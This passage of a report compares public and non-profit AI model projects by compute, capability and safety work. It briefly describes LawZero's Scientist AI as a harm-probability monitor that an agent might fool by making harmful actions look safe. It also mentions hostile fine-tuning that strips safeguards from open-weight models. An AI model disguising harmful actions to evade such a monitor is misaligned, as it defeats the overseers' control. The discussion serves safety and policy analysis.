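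- 6 × 10¹² parameters × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That training run would take about 19 times the compute used for the larger Apertus model. The German supercomputer Jupiter would need more than six months to complete it, running at 30% of peak speed with no other users. A mixture-of-experts design would need much less compute, but some laboratory would still have to give up a large part of its machine for the others.

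### LawZero

LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, launched in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the institute that also took part in the Summit collaboration. LawZero has one research programme, called Scientist AI, whereas a CERN for AI would serve many research groups.

Most companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and no memory. It would form hypotheses that explain the data it receives, then answer questions with probabilities. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes how this could make other systems safer. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold:

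block action *a* if P(harm | *a*, what is known) > threshold

A threshold of 0.1% would block an action with an estimated risk of 0.3%. An agent that takes many actions needs a very low threshold. If it took 10,000 actions, each with a risk just under 0.1%, about ten would still cause harm. But a much lower threshold would also block many harmless actions. The method depends on accurate estimates, especially in situations unlike the training data and when an agent may be trying to make a harmful action look safe.

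LawZero started with 15 staff and nearly $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total above $35 million by August 2025, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025).

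A year later, on 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, about six times what the donors had given. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which total slightly more than 300 million Canadian dollars.

The money is to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing capacity in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero (2026) does not give the number of chips. If half the money went on computing at $2 per H100-hour, it would buy roughly 54 million hours, or 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% of peak speed. That is about nine times the compute used to train the larger Apertus model.

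LawZero has fewer results to show. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*), but this is his judgement of his own work. LawZero's September announcement still describes Scientist AI as "being developed" and expected to provide guardrails for other models. The two governments are therefore funding a test of whether the approach works at scale.

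Support from Canada and Germany also complicates LawZero's independence. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Most of its money will now come from the two governments, whose ministers presented the award as a way to strengthen their countries' own AI capacity.

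### Objections

Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC, objects that a new European facility would duplicate what EuroHPC already provides. He told Research Professional News that the EU should make the most of its existing machines "instead of reinventing the wheel" (*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025). CSC operates one of those machines, so he has an interest, but the compute already available supports his argument. Using all of Jupiter for three months would provide about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times what the larger Apertus run used. Europe could train a far larger public model now if it were willing to put other science on hold.

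Supporters of a new centre can reply that no supercomputing centre will do that, since climate scientists and physicists use the same machine. *Compute for Good* suggests using the AI factories as a pilot for a CERN for AI before building anything. It also recommends reserving some computing for the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, to evaluate frontier systems. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a larger institution. If the idea failed, starting with the AI factories or RAISE would have cost much less than a new machine.

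International bodies are also slow. The gigafactories have taken nearly two years to reach a call for bids, whose deadlines have moved, and chips bought at the start of such a process would be old by the end. Arguably, though, speed depends on how many parties have to agree. Canada announced a letter of intent to support LawZero in February 2026, as The Logic reported, and the joint award with Germany followed seven months later. But when two governments choose one non-profit, researchers elsewhere have no say in what it builds, and LAION wanted them to have a say.

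Some people who worry about AI risk object to a public centre because it would be one more developer racing to build powerful models. One reader argued on the petition's page that advancing capabilities is itself the danger. LAION answers that companies will continue anyway, so the public should at least be able to examine the technology. That argument justifies public research on powerful models better than it justifies training larger ones and giving them away. The objection applies more strongly to a centre that has to earn revenue and help Europe catch up with the United States and China than to LawZero, which is trying to build a different kind of system. If LawZero's Scientist AI became very capable, though, somebody could connect it to software that acts on its answers.

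Export controls could limit both who joins the centre and what it may buy. The best AI chips come from American companies, and the US government restricts their sale, above all to China. A centre open to every country would probably not get them. LAION's list avoided this problem by naming only the United States and close allies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, but the US government could still block the exports. Publishing the weights would also give the results to countries that can't buy the chips. Restricting access could prevent this, but it would also shut out many of the researchers the centre was meant to help.

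## How the cases compare in compute, capability and safety work

No joint international facility exists yet, so the best evidence of what universities and non-profits can do comes from the models they have already trained. The largest of these, the Swiss model Apertus, used about one-eightieth of the estimated compute of the largest commercial model of the same year. Fully open models also score well below the leading commercial ones. The amount of safety work a project did, however, depended surprisingly little on its compute.

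### Training compute

The table lists one main model from each collaboration. Ai2 (2026) announced another language model, Olmo Hybrid, in March, but it has only 7 billion parameters, so the table still lists Olmo 3 for Ai2.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Route to compute | Months from request to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 400 billion | 4.8 × 10²² | Donation from a cloud company | 13 |
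| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Grant on a national supercomputer | 17 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | June 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | Competitive award on a US supercomputer | 12 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yearly share of a national supercomputer | 21 |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2's own clusters | No request needed |
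| Prelude 9B | Late 2026 | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Strategic award on a European supercomputer | About 12 |

The periods in the last column have different starting points. The count starts at the application for BLOOM and RedPajama, and at CoreWeave's promise of GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B. Apertus's 21 months start at the launch of the Swiss AI Initiative, which came with computing time. Prelude's 12 months start at the announcement of OpenEuroLLM's strategic award, so they exclude the wait for a decision.

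The compute figures come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

- BLOOM: 6 × 176 × 10⁹ × 366 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP
- Apertus: 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in the Apertus run in more detail and got a total only 7% higher. According to Hugging Face's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss team later made Apertus 1.5 by training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the entire pretraining of Prelude.

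Google's PaLM had the largest known training run among the models of 2022, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. By the same rule, it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times as much as BLOOM and 50 times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1,200 times as much as RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times as much as Apertus and 450 times as much as Olmo 3.

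The training compute of the largest run in the table grew 16-fold from BLOOM to Apertus, while that of the largest commercial run grew 200-fold from PaLM to Grok 4 over about the same period. Alps would need nearly five years to match the estimated compute for Grok 4, even with all its GH200s running at the per-chip speed reached for Apertus and no other users.

Google published the figures for PaLM, but the estimates for Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 rest on indirect evidence and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Company totals may also include a lot of reinforcement learning, while the table counts only pretraining. Even if Grok 4 took a third of the estimated compute, it would still have used more than 25 times as much as Apertus. There are no comparable estimates for the closed models of 2026. Grok 4 is a year older than Prelude and used an estimated 900 times as much compute, so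 the gap between Prelude and the current frontier is probably even larger.

### Capability in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into a single score. In April 2026 the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, tied at 54.

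The fully open models scored much lower. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* gives Apertus a score of 7.7 on the same index. Olmo 3.1 Think, the model that Ettinger and colleagues describe, scored 14. The exact gaps are uncertain because Artificial Analysis changes its tests from time to time and these two scores have no version number. But a version change is unlikely to account for a gap of 40 points.

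Olmo scored higher although Apertus took almost six times as much pretraining compute, probably because Ai2 had trained Olmo to reason at length.

By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder set of nine tests, covering subjects including office work, software engineering and science. These are some of the scores from its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. Several of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the third column gives the number used.

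| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

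Olmo is not on the list. Apertus has no score on the new tests either, and Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* notes that there is no public service for testing the model.

K2 Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, comes closest to a fully open model in the table, but so far it is only open-weight. *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the model's description on Hugging Face, offers only the finished weights and promises the data, training code and earlier checkpoints for later. MBZUAI nevertheless describes K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in history. The university's K2 Team had called an earlier model "the strongest fully open model" in *K2-V2* (2025).

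According to the description, K2 Horizon also matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on tests of software tools and long tasks. The overall index doesn't support this. Tencent's and DeepSeek's models, both within that size range, score almost twice as high, and Qwen3.8, with about the same number of active parameters, scores slightly higher.

Even so, a university with enough state support can evidently make a model competitive with some companies' open-weight models. It may not need an enormous training run, because the rule of six counts only the parameters in use. If K2 Horizon had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, its pretraining would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of Apertus's total.

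Closed models remain ahead of all fully open ones. Around the time of the November table, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both Meta's Muse Ember and a model in Anthropic's small, inexpensive Haiku line at 36. If both scores come from the same tests, an inexpensive closed model scored twice as high as K2 Horizon.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is harder to measure because it depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6 points in April. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores on a newer version of the test, and the same two models were 12 points apart, at 55 and 43. By November, on an Artificial Analysis ranking where scores run to about 1,800, DeepSeek's model was 7 points behind one setting of Claude Fable 5.2. That difference is well within the margin of error, although ten entries ranked above DeepSeek's.

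Fully open models differ from Kimi and DeepSeek in compute and post-training. Their data may also differ, because a developer that keeps its training text secret can use text it has no right to republish. Publishing the weights can't explain why fully open models are less capable, since Kimi and DeepSeek publish theirs too.

### Safety work by kind

The next table compares what each project said about safety with what it did for its main models.

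| Project | What it said about safety | Work on the models | Safety tests it published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI (GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia) | Outsiders need large models to study their risks | None before release | Memorisation and gender bias in Pythia | Permissive |
| BigScience (BLOOM) | Ethical charter | Removal of some personal details, instruction training | Social bias | Bans 13 kinds of use |
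| Summit group (RedPajama) | Safety and alignment in its ultimate goal | Instruction training | None at release | Permissive |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | Charter of values | Filtering of toxic text and personal details, training on the charter | Harmful requests, bias, toxicity, 12 languages | Permissive |
| Ai2 (Olmo) | No target in its government award | Post-training that reduced toxic output | Toxicity, overall safety score | Permissive |
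| OpenEuroLLM (Prelude) | Plans safety evaluations in all EU languages | None yet | None yet | Permissive |

The groups' stated aims were a poor guide to their later work. The Summit group had the most ambitious goal but published no safety test of its main models when it released them, while Ai2 measured toxicity even though its award set no safety target.

**Data filtering** usually meant removing personal details or offensive text. *BLOOM* describes 200 spare entries that BigScience left in the model's vocabulary, which developers could later use as placeholders for private information.

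Only EleutherAI and its partners removed knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and they did so in research models. The compute required probably didn't stop the others. The filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment used less than 1% of the compute of training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so filtering Apertus's 15 trillion tokens the same way would have added only about 0.1% to its training compute. Building a filter for Apertus's 1,811 languages would have been much harder than running it.

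Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a good reason for such a filter. They argue that alignment alone can't keep people from dangerous information an open model has already learned, because users can train the safeguards out. Yet their own filters didn't cover dangerous subjects, where this reasoning applies best.

**Post-training** varied even among models of similar size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested 13 fully open models on HarmBench, where lower scores are safer. Marin 8B, from an open project led at Stanford, scored 5.1, EuroLLM 9B scored 6.0 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 51.1. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 10.7 and the 32-billion version scored 22.5. Google's open-weight Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 49.4, worse than every fully open model except SmolLM3.

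A developer's choices therefore seem to matter more than its budget. The scores make models look better than they are if they refuse too readily or are too weak to give a harmful answer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that more safety training would have made Apertus less useful, but Qwen2.5 scored 10.6 and was still far more capable.

**Testing before release** was most varied for Apertus. Besides running the standard tests, the Swiss team set up a public collection of bad answers so that users could report problems after release. The team also published results showing that both versions of Apertus were worse at recognising implicit toxicity than all seven open-weight models compared.

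**Licences** have become less restrictive. BLOOM's licence was the only one in the table that forbade harmful uses. The OSAI Index (2025), a European index of open-source AI, lists Apertus under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no such restrictions. OpenEuroLLM also chose Apache 2.0 for Prelude. The change reduces safety only slightly, because BLOOM's restrictions were hard to enforce.

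Full openness has done most for safety through **research by others**. Researchers were still using Pythia's checkpoints in 2026, and Yuan He and colleagues needed Olmo's training text to explain why models contradict themselves. Larger open models can also correct findings from small ones. The Pythia team found that a text's place in the training order made almost no difference to memorisation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted book passages at different stages of Apertus's training and found that, among the passages it remembered best, it reproduced those inserted earlier more fully, in places by about 50 extra tokens out of 500. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the Apertus team used a training method meant to prevent memorisation.

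A project can also become less transparent between releases. Artificial Analysis gives the first Apertus and two Olmo 3 models the top score of 89 on an openness index where GPT-5 nano gets 6. AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, grades the public summaries of training data that developers write under the EU's AI Act. It gave the first Apertus summary 92.9% for transparency, but its *Apertus v1.5* gives the successor's summary 54.2%. One stated reason is that the new summary says the team used web crawlers but gives no details about them.

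### Whether openness makes powerful models safer

The *International AI Safety Report* said in 2025 that outsiders can examine a published model more thoroughly and that nobody can recall it afterwards. Few people dispute either point, but there is disagreement over which matters more as models become more capable.

Ai2 defends publishing its models by comparing them with what people can already download. By this test, a release adds little danger as long as similar models are available, and a model fails only if it would be the first to offer some dangerous ability. Every model in the compute table passes easily. But the test has no fixed limit, so if each developer goes only slightly beyond the last, downloadable models could become dangerous without any single release failing it.

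OpenAI's researchers used a more absolute standard. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how, before OpenAI published gpt-oss's weights, they retrained the model as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could help people with only basic training create known biological or chemical threats.

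By that standard, a model that reaches "High" after hostile retraining is too dangerous to publish, even if its normal version refuses every harmful request. This is the better test for a developer near the frontier because it measures what users could turn the model into. But it depends on the developer's own testers being as skilled as later attackers, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, developers might be able to publish it at a level of general ability that would otherwise be too risky. Their evidence comes from small models, though, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

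The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may still publish such models but must assess and reduce the risks. Apertus 1.5 has used about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its extra training, so a future version trained with 50% more compute would exceed the threshold. Regulators can check compute fairly easily, but it is a rough measure of danger. K2 Horizon, for example, is more capable than Apertus but would be well below the threshold if it was trained on as much text.

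The 2026 scores can be used to argue both for and against releasing model weights. If DeepSeek's open weights can come close to a recent Claude model, keeping university models private does little to keep strong AI out of attackers' hands. But governments would also have little time between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and anyone being able to download it.

### What slowed or ended the projects

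Training took little of the time shown in the first table. It accounted for about seven weeks of GPT-NeoX-20B's 13 months, three and a half months of BLOOM's 17, and three months of Apertus's 21. Ai2 had its own clusters and went from the start of pretraining to an evaluated Olmo 3 in 56 days.

Reviews caused some of the delay. The Summit group applied in June 2022 and got access the following January, a wait that made up more than half of the time it took to release its model. OpenEuroLLM announced its main award ten months into its project. A wait does less damage if a group can do other work in the meantime, as BigScience did when it collected its text.

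Older and newer chips caused different problems. BigScience's first large trial failed because of its V100s, and the Summit group had to train more cautiously on theirs. The newer GH200s supported better number formats, but their software was less mature. Coles and colleagues report that a new mathematical function the Apertus team used inside each layer stopped the model from running at scale with some versions of the software. Engineers at the computing centre wrote their own code for the function, which fixed the problem and ran about 20% faster.

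Awarded computing time can go to waste if it expires before a project is ready to use it. OpenEuroLLM's 3 million hours on Leonardo expired before the consortium had settled on its main design. The Summit award ended after a year, and the partners never trained the larger models they had considered. The Swiss universities receive computing time every year, so they could continue training Apertus. CSCS (2026) expects regular updates to the model over the coming years.

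Losing a donor has been less damaging than one might expect. EleutherAI continued its work through several changes of main supporter. Ai2 is at greater risk because its main backer is moving from general funding to funding individual proposals.

Companies have also hired away people who knew how to train the models. The clearest case is Ai2, which lost its chief executive and at least a fifth of Olmo 3's core contributors to Microsoft. EleutherAI had earlier lost volunteers to OpenAI and Stability AI. Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang and Lucile Saulnier, who had helped design BLOOM or build its training text, all helped create the first model from the French company Mistral in 2023. They came from another company, Hugging Face, but they took their experience from BigScience with them.

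These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted departures across all the projects. The causes also vary. Pay matters, as Stella Biderman recognised when EleutherAI was still relying on volunteers. But Ai2's board chair said that Ali Farhadi left to work on the largest models, which he could not have done at Ai2 even with a higher salary. If that is common, the shortage of compute leads people to leave these projects, as well as limiting the size of the models.

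The effects of departures and money are also hard to separate. Ai2's newer models are smaller and more scientific, but its main funder's priorities were changing as people left. The Swiss project has so far kept more of its leadership. Martin Jaggi and Imanol Schlag, two of the three leaders named in the first Apertus report, were still speaking for the project in July 2026, when it released the model that Xu and colleagues describe. Much of the first core team came from the two universities, where doctoral students leave when they finish, so the project will have to keep replacing people even if no company recruits them.
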